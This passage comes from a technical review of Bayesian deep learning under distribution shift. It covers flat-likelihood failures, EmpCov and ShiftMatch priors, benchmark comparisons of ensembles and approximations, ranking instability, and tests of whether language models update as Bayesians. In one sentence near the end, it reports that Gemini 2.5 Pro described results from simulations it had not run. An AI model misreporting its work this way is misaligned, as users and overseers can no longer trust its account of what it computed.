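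Without the ReLU, the positive and negative values would cancel, so the mean would be 0, the same as the MAP output. The Bayesian prediction would differ only in having a standard deviation of 3. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mean always equals the MAP prediction in Bayesian linear regression, and they say the same of Gaussian process regression. Averaging therefore doesn't make these models' central forecast less accurate, and it adds uncertainty that the MAP estimate leaves out.

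The damage can be worse in a classifier, where a large enough value on the new input can determine which class a sampled network chooses, regardless of the rest of the image. Izmailov and colleagues show that this happens under conditions that include a limit on the size of the other weights.

### From black pixels to any fixed combination

Inputs that are always zero are rare outside image data, and someone can simply delete them. The more general result concerns training inputs that all satisfy a linear equation:

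c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

Suppose a linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training data. If the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variances, then the matching combination of each unit's weights and bias has the same posterior as prior. The proof rotates the axes so that the constant combination becomes a single input that is always zero. Rotation leaves this prior unchanged, so the argument about black pixels applies.

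For example, suppose a model applies weights w₁ and w₂ to readings from two thermometers that always agreed in training. The training data give information about w₁ + w₂ but not about w₁ − w₂. At a new hospital, the first thermometer reads a degree too high and the second a degree too low, which changes the weighted sum by w₁ − w₂. With independent N(0, 1) priors on the weights, that change has a posterior standard deviation of 1.41. The MAP estimate sets the two weights equal, so the errors cancel and its prediction stays the same.

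Near-dependencies cause the same problem. Izmailov and colleagues found the directions in which MNIST images varied most and least, and compared the first-layer weights along each. In directions with little variation, the sampled weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

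Convolutional networks apply one small filter at every position in an image, so a weight applied to a black corner in one place is applied to ink in another. The relevant dependencies for these networks are therefore those shared by all the patches the filter covers. This helps predict which changes to the input will do damage. Moving a digit sideways leaves the patches almost unchanged, and convolutional Bayesian networks coped well with it. Random noise, however, adds variation in every direction, including those where the weights are still random.

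### What happened to image classifiers

The accuracy problem first appeared in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample weights for a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. The training set was 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Three independent runs produced 240 networks each. Averaging the predictions within a run gave a mean accuracy of 89.6% on clean test images, against 83.4% for conventionally trained networks. The advantage disappeared on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, where average accuracy was 70.9% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 71.0% for conventional training.

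The most striking result came at the strongest pixelation, where the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%, even though the Bayesian average was more than 5 points better on clean images. The formal results for Bayesian averages assume ReLU-like units, but this network used Swish, a smooth alternative. The mechanism still applies, because with Swish the unit in the worked example would have a mean output of about 1.03, while its MAP output would still be 0.

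Sampling a ResNet-20 took so much computation that Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks to investigate the cause. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST. These are some of its accuracies:

| Test digits | MAP | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
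| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

A convolutional Bayesian network trained on MNIST scored nearly 20 points below the MAP network on greyscale photographs of house numbers, but the fully connected Bayesian and MAP networks performed about equally. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another collection, the Bayesian average beat the MAP network. Sampling the posterior accurately therefore does not always reduce accuracy under shift.

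In a very small training set, some combinations of pixels happen to stay constant, so the same weakness can appear without any shift. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90%.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that corrupted images are often still easy to recognise and that a good account of uncertainty should reflect this, so corruption alone does not justify a Bayesian network's uncertainty. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a small convolutional network, the Bayesian average had better log-likelihood and calibration than the MAP network on average, but it was worse on both measures for the strongest pixelation and for impulse noise, which changes isolated pixels.

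The MAP network's robustness also depends on whether training penalises large weights and on how large the starting weights are. If changing a weight doesn't affect the likelihood, only the penalty pulls that weight towards zero. Without the penalty, it keeps its random starting value. Izmailov and colleagues found that unpenalised networks stayed fairly robust because training usually starts from small weights. Larger starting weights made them less robust to most corruptions.

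### A prior matched to the data

The proposed repair, called EmpCov, gives each first-layer unit's weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never varied, the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the weight in the worked example has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its unit's mean output falls from 1.20 to 0.012. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

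In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, it improved results on most corruptions, but the Bayesian average still did worse than the MAP network on images with altered contrast.

The EmpCov prior barely improved accuracy on MNIST digits with added brightness or fog. Both corruptions raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. If that change is negative enough, the ReLU returns zero everywhere and the filter's information is lost. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a second prior, SumFilter, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog, but not under Gaussian noise.

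A "cold posterior" sharpens the whole posterior by raising both the likelihood and the prior to a power above 1. With a power of 100, the N(0, 1) weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, which cuts the unit's mean output to 0.12. Changing the power of the likelihood alone would leave the mean output at 1.20. In the experiments, cold posteriors helped against some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy on MNIST digits with added brightness or a stripe.

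EmpCov assumes that input directions that vary little in the training data are unimportant. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, contrast it with Arnold Zellner's older prior, which allows larger weights in those directions. They suspect that Zellner's prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where directions with little variation are probably uninformative.

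A deployer has to decide which assumption fits. Suppose no patient at the training hospital received a certain drug, but many at the new one do. The input recording that drug was always zero in training, like a black pixel. EmpCov and the MAP estimate both treat the drug as having almost no effect, which could be dangerously wrong. A wide prior at least reflects that nobody has measured the effect. The opposite problem arises when a misleading input varies a lot in training. In one experiment, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not in testing. EmpCov did not really improve on the ordinary Gaussian prior there, and it lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

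### What later work has changed

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published samples from the three ResNet-20 runs. The runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than the variation within each run, so they had probably explored different parts of the posterior. The original experiments had already shown that one run agreed with the other two on 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones. The exact size of the 25-point gap is therefore uncertain, but it is much larger than the differences between runs.

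Wang and Aitchison's method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the deployment data and produced a larger improvement than EmpCov. It takes a batch of deployment inputs and transforms their values at each layer so that the mean and covariance match those in training. A direction with no variation in training then has none in deployment, so the random weights have nothing to act on. On the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions, ShiftMatch raised the accuracy of the sampled ResNet-20 by 24.6 points and that of an ensemble of conventionally trained networks by 12.4 points, leaving the two about equal. The flat-likelihood explanation predicts the larger gain for the Bayesian average, but the ensemble's gain shows that corruption also reduces accuracy in other ways.

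ShiftMatch needs a batch of inputs with similar corruption, which a system handling one patient at a time may not have. It also assumes that the change in the inputs is an artefact. If patients on a new ward do have higher temperatures, matching the averages would make their data look like the old patients' data and erase information the model needs.

*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) puts the randomness in the hidden units, multiplying each unit's output by random variables. The reasoning is that corrupted inputs shift the outputs of every layer, so a network should allow for variation in those outputs.

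More recent results suggest that forecasts do not always become suitably uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested networks on inputs from regions left out of training and found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ReLU units was comparatively accurate there but became overconfident. Larger datasets may not remove the prior's influence. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) found, for a simplified prior, that uncertainty in the forecasts does not shrink if the network grows in proportion to the data.

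Checking which weights still follow their prior can be a misleading way to find the unconstrained inputs. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a network with M hidden units and no ReLU, whose output is a straight line through the origin. The line's slope is a sum of M products, each of two weights. If the data fix the slope at 1, the two weights in each product have a covariance of only 1/M, and their variances approach those of the prior as M grows. With 1,000 hidden units, each weight therefore looks almost like a draw from the prior, even though the data have determined every prediction.

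Examining the forecasts directly is more informative. A deployer can take held-out cases, shift them along a direction in which the training inputs hardly varied, and see whether the sampled networks' forecasts start to diverge. Someone who knows the setting can then judge whether that shift should change the answer.

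## Choosing an approximation by how it holds up under shift

Few deployers can sample a large network's posterior accurately, so most choose an approximation that takes less compute. The approximations keep different hypotheses, so their predictions differ where the training data don't determine the answer. Theory gives little guidance on which will do best at a new site. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that train each method on one distribution and test it on others.

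### What the scores measure and what they hide

To compare methods under shift, researchers train them all on the same data and score their forecasts on both ordinary held-out cases and shifted ones. Some create the shift themselves, for example by blurring photographs, which lets them increase it in steps. Others collect cases from a different place or year, which is more realistic but usually changes several things at once.

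Accuracy is the simplest score, but it ignores confidence. The log-likelihood rewards well-placed confidence, but a few cases can dominate it. An outcome given a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the negative log-likelihood, as much as 131 outcomes given a probability of 0.9. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, has the opposite weakness, because it penalises forecasts of 1% and 0.01% almost equally when an unlikely event happens.

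To measure calibration error, researchers group forecasts by confidence and average the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can score perfectly by forecasting the overall outcome frequencies for every case, even though such forecasts wouldn't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another. Calibration error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, add a signed version that is negative when a model is mostly overconfident. They report both versions because opposite errors can cancel in the signed one.

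In selective prediction, the system hands its least certain cases to a person, and researchers measure the error rate on the rest. Averaging that error rate over every possible share of cases kept gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. The area depends on how the model ranks cases by certainty, not on the size of its stated probabilities, so a model can do well even if all those probabilities are too high. The area also tends to fall when accuracy rises, even if the model is no better at ranking its own mistakes.

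### How ensembles became the method to beat

Ovadia and colleagues compared conventional networks with several approximations on images, text and advertising data. In the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Deep ensembles usually did best, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' extra size does not explain their advantage.

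Variational inference, which usually describes a single region of the parameter space, did best on heavily shifted handwritten digits but was difficult to get working on larger image collections and on text. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant chosen on validation data, gave good calibration on unshifted test images, but its calibration worsened as the shift increased. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

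Seligmann and colleagues tested methods under natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and product reviews by new reviewers. They also built ensembles of single-region methods. On the three image classification tasks, every such ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any single-region method. On the two text tasks, which used a small pre-trained language model, ensembles brought almost no benefit. Two forms of variational inference were the most accurate methods on those tasks, but they were no better calibrated than the MAP estimate.

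Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all their members started from the same pre-trained weights and ended up at the same peak of the posterior. This can't be the whole explanation, since the image classifiers also started from shared pre-trained weights and their ensembles helped.

### Sleep scoring across laboratories and species

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on recordings of sleeping rodents. The task was to label each four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep, using three channels of brain and muscle signals. They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, which contained about 3.5 million labelled windows, and kept 36 recordings for tuning and 36 for an ordinary test.

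The five shifted cohorts were much smaller. One had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. Two were of ordinary mice from two other laboratories, with 4 recordings in one cohort and 6 in the other. Another had 4 recordings of mutant mice from one of those laboratories, and the last had 8 recordings of rats from a third laboratory. The outside laboratories also recorded one of the brain signals differently, so the study can't separate the effects of species, genotype and equipment.

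Sørensen and colleagues used two architectures. U-Sleep is a convolutional network, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. The table gives each method's results averaged over the five shifted cohorts, with accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points.

| Method | Source of the forecast | U-Sleep accuracy | U-Sleep calibration error | CNN-GRU accuracy | CNN-GRU calibration error |
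|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | One network | 84.6 | 7.7 | 86.4 | 7.1 |
| Temperature scaling | The MAP network, rescaled | 84.6 | 7.2 | 86.4 | 7.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | A Gaussian over the last layer's weights | 84.6 | 7.7 | 86.4 | 7.1 |
| SWA | One network, its weights averaged over further training | 85.8 | 6.3 | 85.9 | 7.1 |
| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to those same weights | 86.7 | 5.5 | 86.8 | 7.0 |
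| Variational gradient descent | A Gaussian of fixed width | 82.1 | 8.1 | 87.9 | 7.6 |
| Mean-field variational inference | A separate Gaussian for each weight | 85.1 | 10.0 | 87.4 | 8.2 |
| Langevin sampling | Weights visited during noisy training | 86.8 | 6.2 | 87.2 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | Ten MAP networks | 89.0 | 4.7 | 88.0 | 6.6 |
| MultiSWA | Ten SWA networks | 88.8 | 4.4 | 85.8 | 7.2 |
| MultiSWAG | Ten SWAG Gaussians | 88.9 | 4.8 | 86.8 | 7.2 |

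On familiar mice, all the methods had similar accuracy, between 93.8% and 95.6%. The shift lowered every method's accuracy and widened the differences. With U-Sleep under the shift, the deep ensemble was 4.4 points more accurate than the MAP estimate. Its calibration error was also much lower than the MAP estimate's, but still more than twice the 2.1 points it had on familiar mice.

The gains were smaller with CNN-GRU, and the fall in calibration error from 7.1 to 6.6 is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The ensemble's average log-likelihood improved from −0.423 to −0.347. Variational gradient descent came close, at −0.356, but its calibration error was higher than the MAP estimate's. Whether averaging improved this network's probabilities therefore depends partly on which score is used.

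Accuracy alone would have been misleading too. Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program that Sørensen and colleagues retrained as a baseline, was 88.6% accurate on the shifted cohorts, almost level with the best ensemble. Its average log loss was 0.676, against 0.299 for the ensemble, because it often assigned high probability to the wrong label.

Mean-field variational inference tended to be underconfident. With U-Sleep on familiar mice, it was 94.4% accurate and had a calibration error of 7.3 points. Overconfidence could account for at most 5.6 of those points, since confidence can't exceed 100%, so the rest must come from underconfidence.

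These averages come from few recordings. The 95% interval for U-Sleep's MAP accuracy, from five training runs, was ±3.5 points. The intervals for the ensembles were narrower, partly because Sørensen and colleagues drew them all from one pool of 20 networks, so many ensembles shared members.

### Cases on which human scorers disagreed

Better probabilities helped with some uses of the forecasts. On the shifted cohorts, MultiSWAG cut U-Sleep's area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, from 0.054 to 0.026. A deep ensemble cut CNN-GRU's from 0.055 to 0.036, but SWA raised it to 0.064.

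Sørensen and colleagues checked whether the networks were less certain about windows on which two people, independently scoring the recordings from the outside laboratories, had disagreed. They measured how often a randomly chosen disputed window had a more uncertain forecast than an undisputed one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The MAP estimates scored 0.76 with U-Sleep and 0.75 with CNN-GRU. The nine methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77, with no systematic improvement.

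A likely reason is that scorers disagree when the signal or the scoring convention is ambiguous. For the network, this disagreement is noise, whereas averaging over hypotheses mainly adds information about epistemic uncertainty. When Sørensen and colleagues separated noise from epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic part generally predicted disagreement less well than total uncertainty did, and the noise part was not consistently better than the total.

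The methods ranked differently again at distinguishing shifted recordings from familiar ones. The best averaging method scored 0.85 on the same kind of scale, but Spindle scored 0.88 despite its poor log-likelihood. A hospital that wants to send ambiguous cases to a second reader therefore has to test the methods on that task directly.

### Fine-tuning a language model

For a large language model, even a small ensemble is expensive. Many developers fine-tune such models by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W fixed and adds a correction:

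W + (α/r) B A

Here A and B are narrow trained matrices that share an inner dimension r, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single correction with a distribution over corrections. For each of A and B, the method learns a distribution over a much smaller matrix U, which was 9 × 9 in the main experiments. It expands U to full size using two other learned matrices, then adds random variation. To make a forecast, it averages the outputs from several sampled corrections. If the distributions shrink to single points, the method becomes ordinary LoRA.

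Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They then tested it on exam questions from other subjects. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | OpenBookQA | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 9.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
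| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Laplace on all LoRA weights | 3.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA was the best calibrated in three of the four distant subjects. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on the training task, on two sets of similar science questions and on the fourth distant subject, engineering, where its calibration error was 12.8 against 20.4 for Bayesian-LoRA. Lin and colleagues argue that a correction fitted after training amounts to a fixed rescaling, which becomes inaccurate when the shift is large. The engineering result doesn't fit this explanation, because temperature scaling is exactly a fixed rescaling and also beat Bayesian-LoRA there. Average log loss on engineering was almost the same for Bayesian-LoRA (1.26) and Laplace (1.27).

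Accuracy gaps of a few points may mean little in this comparison. Temperature scaling can't change which answer a model ranks first, yet its engineering accuracy was 44.4%, against 41.2% for the MAP estimate, presumably because the two figures come from different training runs. The comparison also leaves out ensembles of independently fine-tuned models. Its only ensemble combines snapshots from a single run, and had a calibration error of about 29 to 33 in the distant subjects.

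Assigning 25% to each of four answers gives a loss of 1.39 nats per question. In the distant subjects, the MAP estimate did worse than this, with losses between 1.90 and 2.19. Bayesian-LoRA's losses were between 1.20 and 1.42, and on law it did no better than uniform guessing.

### How far the order of methods can be trusted

The best method in the sleep study depends on how one summarises the results. With both architectures, the deep ensemble had the best average log-likelihood on the shifted cohorts. But when Sørensen and colleagues ranked all 24 models within each cohort and averaged the ranks, MultiSWAG came first with 4.7, ahead of the ensemble with 6.2.

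Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied how much such rankings depend on chance. They trained six methods on small samples from five regression datasets, with up to 50 different samples at each size. Their main score measures how far the whole predicted distribution lies from the outcome. They modelled each result as the sum of the method's long-run average, an effect shared by every method trained on that sample, and noise whose size depends on the method. From this they calculated the probability that dropout (here, switching off random units during prediction and averaging many passes) has a better long-run average than a deep ensemble.

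| Dataset | 30 training cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training cases and almost certainly worse with 200. SWAG, one of the steadier methods in the sleep study, scored about six times worse than the ensemble on the synthetic data with 50 cases, even after Zhan and colleagues excluded runs that failed to converge. They tested small networks without distribution shift, so testing under shift adds another source of variation to those they measured.

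Knowing which method has the better average doesn't guarantee that a repeat of the experiment would show it. Zhan and colleagues calculate the smallest true difference that a new experiment would have an 80% chance of getting in the right direction:

smallest detectable difference = 0.84 × √( V + σ_A² + σ_B² )

Here V is the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the averages, and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' results. On the synthetic data with 50 cases, this came to 0.021. The estimated difference was 0.015, so a new experiment would have favoured the better method only 72% of the time.

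For a deployer, the corresponding experiment is the next site. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 2 points at five test sites, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sites. If the sites come from a common normal distribution, A has about a 73% chance of winning at a sixth site. Testing many more sites would determine the average gap precisely, but would raise that chance only to 75%.

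Before looking at the results, a tester should choose the score that matches the intended decision. Each method needs several training runs, using the same samples across methods so that the comparison is paired, and the tester should report failed runs. The tester should also hold out whole sites and publish the result for each one, because an average can hide a site where the preferred method did worst. If the difference between two methods is smaller than the test can detect, cost is a better reason to choose between them than the score.

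### Why a closer approximation can do worse

A closer approximation to the exact posterior does not necessarily hold up better under shift. Seligmann and colleagues compared methods' forecasts on corrupted photographs with those from the published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. Three single-region methods, including dropout and SWAG, came closer to this reference than a deep ensemble did, although deep ensembles have usually held up better under shift than such methods. The reference is imperfect, since its independent runs disagreed on many corrupted images.

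The coin that had only ever started heads-up shows how this can happen. For a tails-up flip, hypothesis A gives heads a chance of 0.7 and B gives it 0.3, so with even odds the exact posterior forecasts 0.5. A crude approximation that keeps only A forecasts 0.7. The table shows how much each forecast is expected to lose per tails-up flip, in nats, beyond the loss of someone who knows the true chance:

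| | If A is true | If B is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Approximation that keeps only A | 0 | 0.339 | 0.169 |

The exact posterior does better on average if A and B are equally likely, but the crude approximation does better if A is true. A more accurate approximation of the posterior therefore helps only to the extent that the prior describes the conditions the learner will be deployed in, and the usual Gaussian priors on network weights were not chosen for that purpose.

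This may help explain the record of deep ensembles. In exact averaging, weights that the training data don't constrain keep random values from the prior, but in an ensemble of MAP estimates, a penalty on large weights pulls them towards zero. The ensemble still averages over different solutions to the training task, but its members may agree on an input about which the training data provide no evidence, so their agreement there is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

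The sleep study compares MultiSWAG with a deep ensemble more directly. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG approximated the posterior around each of ten solutions. It scored 95.5% on familiar mice, compared with 95.1% for the deep ensemble, but 86.8% on the shifted cohorts, compared with 88.0%. With U-Sleep, the two scored about the same under shift.

### What the gains cost

In the sleep study, a deep ensemble took ten times as much training and ten times as much computation per forecast as a single network. SWAG added only about 10% to the training, but each forecast averaged 30 sampled networks. SWAG improved accuracy under shift by 2.1 points with U-Sleep and 0.4 with CNN-GRU, while the ensemble improved it by 4.4 and 1.6. MultiSWAG used 300 sampled networks per forecast and was no more accurate than the plain ensemble with either architecture. Mean-field variational inference took two and a half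 times as much training as the MAP estimate, including the MAP run it started from, and had worse calibration error.

*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) describes two general limits of the Laplace approximation. It requires the second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of computation to calculate and invert for a large network, and it captures only the shape of the posterior near one solution. Restricting it to the last layer reduces the computation, but that version left the sleep forecasts essentially unchanged and did not improve calibration on the engineering questions.

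The computing requirements look different for language models. Lin and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of three takes three times the training time, memory and prediction time of ordinary LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA took 23% more training time and almost no extra memory, but prediction took 2.8 times as long with four samples. The Laplace approximation on all LoRA weights added only 12% to training time, but prediction took 4.4 times as long. If a model answers many questions, the Laplace approximation could therefore take more time overall than Bayesian-LoRA.

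For a network small enough to train several times, an ensemble of about five is a sensible starting point, and a method that uses less compute should match it on held-out sites before replacing it. For a fine-tuned language model, the evidence doesn't support a single default. Temperature scaling takes almost no compute and doesn't change the model's answers, so a more complex method should at least beat it on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

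## Checking networks trained to imitate Bayesian inference

The methods compared so far approximate the posterior for one dataset at a time. A network trained in advance on many simulated datasets can instead output an approximate posterior or forecast for a new dataset in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses. Such a network needs a separate check because it can fail in a way that an exact method can't.

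### Where the prior comes from

Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, describe the usual recipe. Draw parameters θ from a prior, simulate a dataset D with those parameters, and repeat many times. Then train a network q(θ | D) to give high probability to the parameters behind each dataset. With log loss, the average training loss is

average over D from p(D) of KL( p(θ | D), q(θ | D) ) + constant

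where p(θ | D) is the exact posterior and the constant doesn't depend on the network. The loss is lowest when the output equals the exact posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce.

The distribution of parameters in the training simulations acts as the prior, even if no one chose it for that purpose. Training averages only over datasets drawn from the simulator's distribution p(D), so it hardly constrains the output for datasets that the simulator rarely or never produces. Applying the network to such datasets is a covariate shift in which each input is a whole dataset.

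Three kinds of network work this way:

- In simulation-based inference, scientists train a network on runs of a simulator, such as a model of an epidemic, and use it to infer the simulator's parameters from real data.
- A prior-fitted network takes a labelled table and some unlabelled rows, and forecasts the missing labels. Its developers train it on millions of synthetic tables, and the program that generates those tables defines the prior. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known examples.
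- In in-context learning, a transformer, the architecture behind language models, makes predictions from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats this as inference over hidden concepts that the prompt might be illustrating. For a language model, the prior would come from the mixture of tasks in its training text.

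### A slope missing from training

Suppose a network trains on tasks of the form y = slope × x + noise, where the slope is always −1 or +1, equally often. The noise has variance σ² = 0.25, and the squares of the inputs average 1. The deployed task has a slope of 0.5. Under the training prior, the exact posterior log odds of +1 against −1 are

2 Σ x_i y_i / σ²

With a true slope of 0.5, each example adds 4 nats on average to the log odds in favour of +1, because +1 is the closest hypothesis available. After five examples, the odds are typically hundreds of millions to one. The exact forecast at x = 2 is then 2, but the true value is 1. A learner with an N(0, 1) prior over slopes would forecast about 0.95 after five examples and 0.98 after sixteen.

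If the network forecasts 2, it has computed the right posterior for the wrong prior. More accurate inference would not help, because any exact method with that prior also gives 2. The remedy is to train on more varied slopes.

The network might instead forecast 3. No posterior over these two slopes can produce that, since averaging them always gives a forecast between −2 and 2. A forecast of −0.4 would require nearly even odds, which the examples rule out. The network can produce such forecasts because its training data contain few similar prompts. With sixteen examples, only about one training prompt in 30,000 has a best-fitting slope between −0.5 and 0.5. In these cases the approximation itself has failed, and comparing the forecast with an exact calculation reveals this immediately.

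The network might also forecast a value near 1. Its answer would then be better because it departed from exact inference under its training prior.

### How many training tasks are enough

Transformers can learn to solve regression tasks that were not in their training set if their training tasks are varied enough. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with eight inputs and up to sixteen examples per prompt. They trained each transformer only on a fixed set of coefficient vectors drawn from a Gaussian, and varied the size of the set. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of two exact Bayesian methods, one with a prior limited to the training vectors and one with the full Gaussian prior. The second is equivalent to ridge regression,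 which penalises large coefficients.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched exact inference under the limited prior, doing well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than exact inference did. More training data per task moved the transformer towards the limited prior when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000. Its success on new tasks meant a slightly higher training loss than exact inference would have achieved.

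The threshold also depended on the network. Stronger penalties on large weights lowered it, while adding or widening layers raised it. For a smaller transformer, it was about 2,900 tasks. A deployer therefore can't work out a network's effective prior from its list of training tasks alone, and a larger network's predictions may stay closer to the same training tasks. The new tasks came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with coefficients ten times larger.

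Later work supports the general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same transition in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), longer training worsened performance on new tasks when there were few training tasks but improved it when there were many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two simplified learners. More varied tasks helped both on new tasks, but only one lost much accuracy on the training tasks.

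### Whether language models update as Bayesians

Nobody can write down the training prior of a large language model, so researchers have looked for tests that don't require it. One uses the martingale property. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely it considers each next observation. For example, after two heads in three flips, a learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another head would raise this to 0.667 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

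In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to language models. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that the models failed it on simulated coin flips and normally distributed data. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes the weaker claim that the models behave like Bayesians only when their forecasts are averaged over different orderings of the same evidence.

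Other evidence is more favourable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models that had only been pre-trained, and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. A linear readout of the models' internal activations approximated the exact posterior over those states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These results are compatible with failures of the martingale test, since a model can approximate the posterior closely and still make small systematic errors.

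Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models with exact calculations. In their ProteinWorld task, a model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probability distributions. When the models had to answer immediately, their posteriors were far from the exact ones. By the end, they assigned the correct class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an exact learner that chose its own experiments did.

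When newer models could write out their reasoning first, their posteriors were almost exact, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but reported results from simulations it had not run. Given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation, and its posterior came close to the reference.

These experiments show that a capable model with the right tools can apply Bayes' rule to a stated problem. In ordinary use, the prompt does not state a prior, and correct arithmetic won't fix an unsuitable one. A model's answers in separate conversations may not even reflect a single prior. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, most sets of answers broke basic rules of probability, for almost every model and rule they tested. Gemini's inconsistency rate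 fell to 10% when the questions were in one conversation. A deployer who wants Bayesian updating can have the model write down its prior and likelihood, so that a person can inspect the prior, and then calculate the posterior in code.
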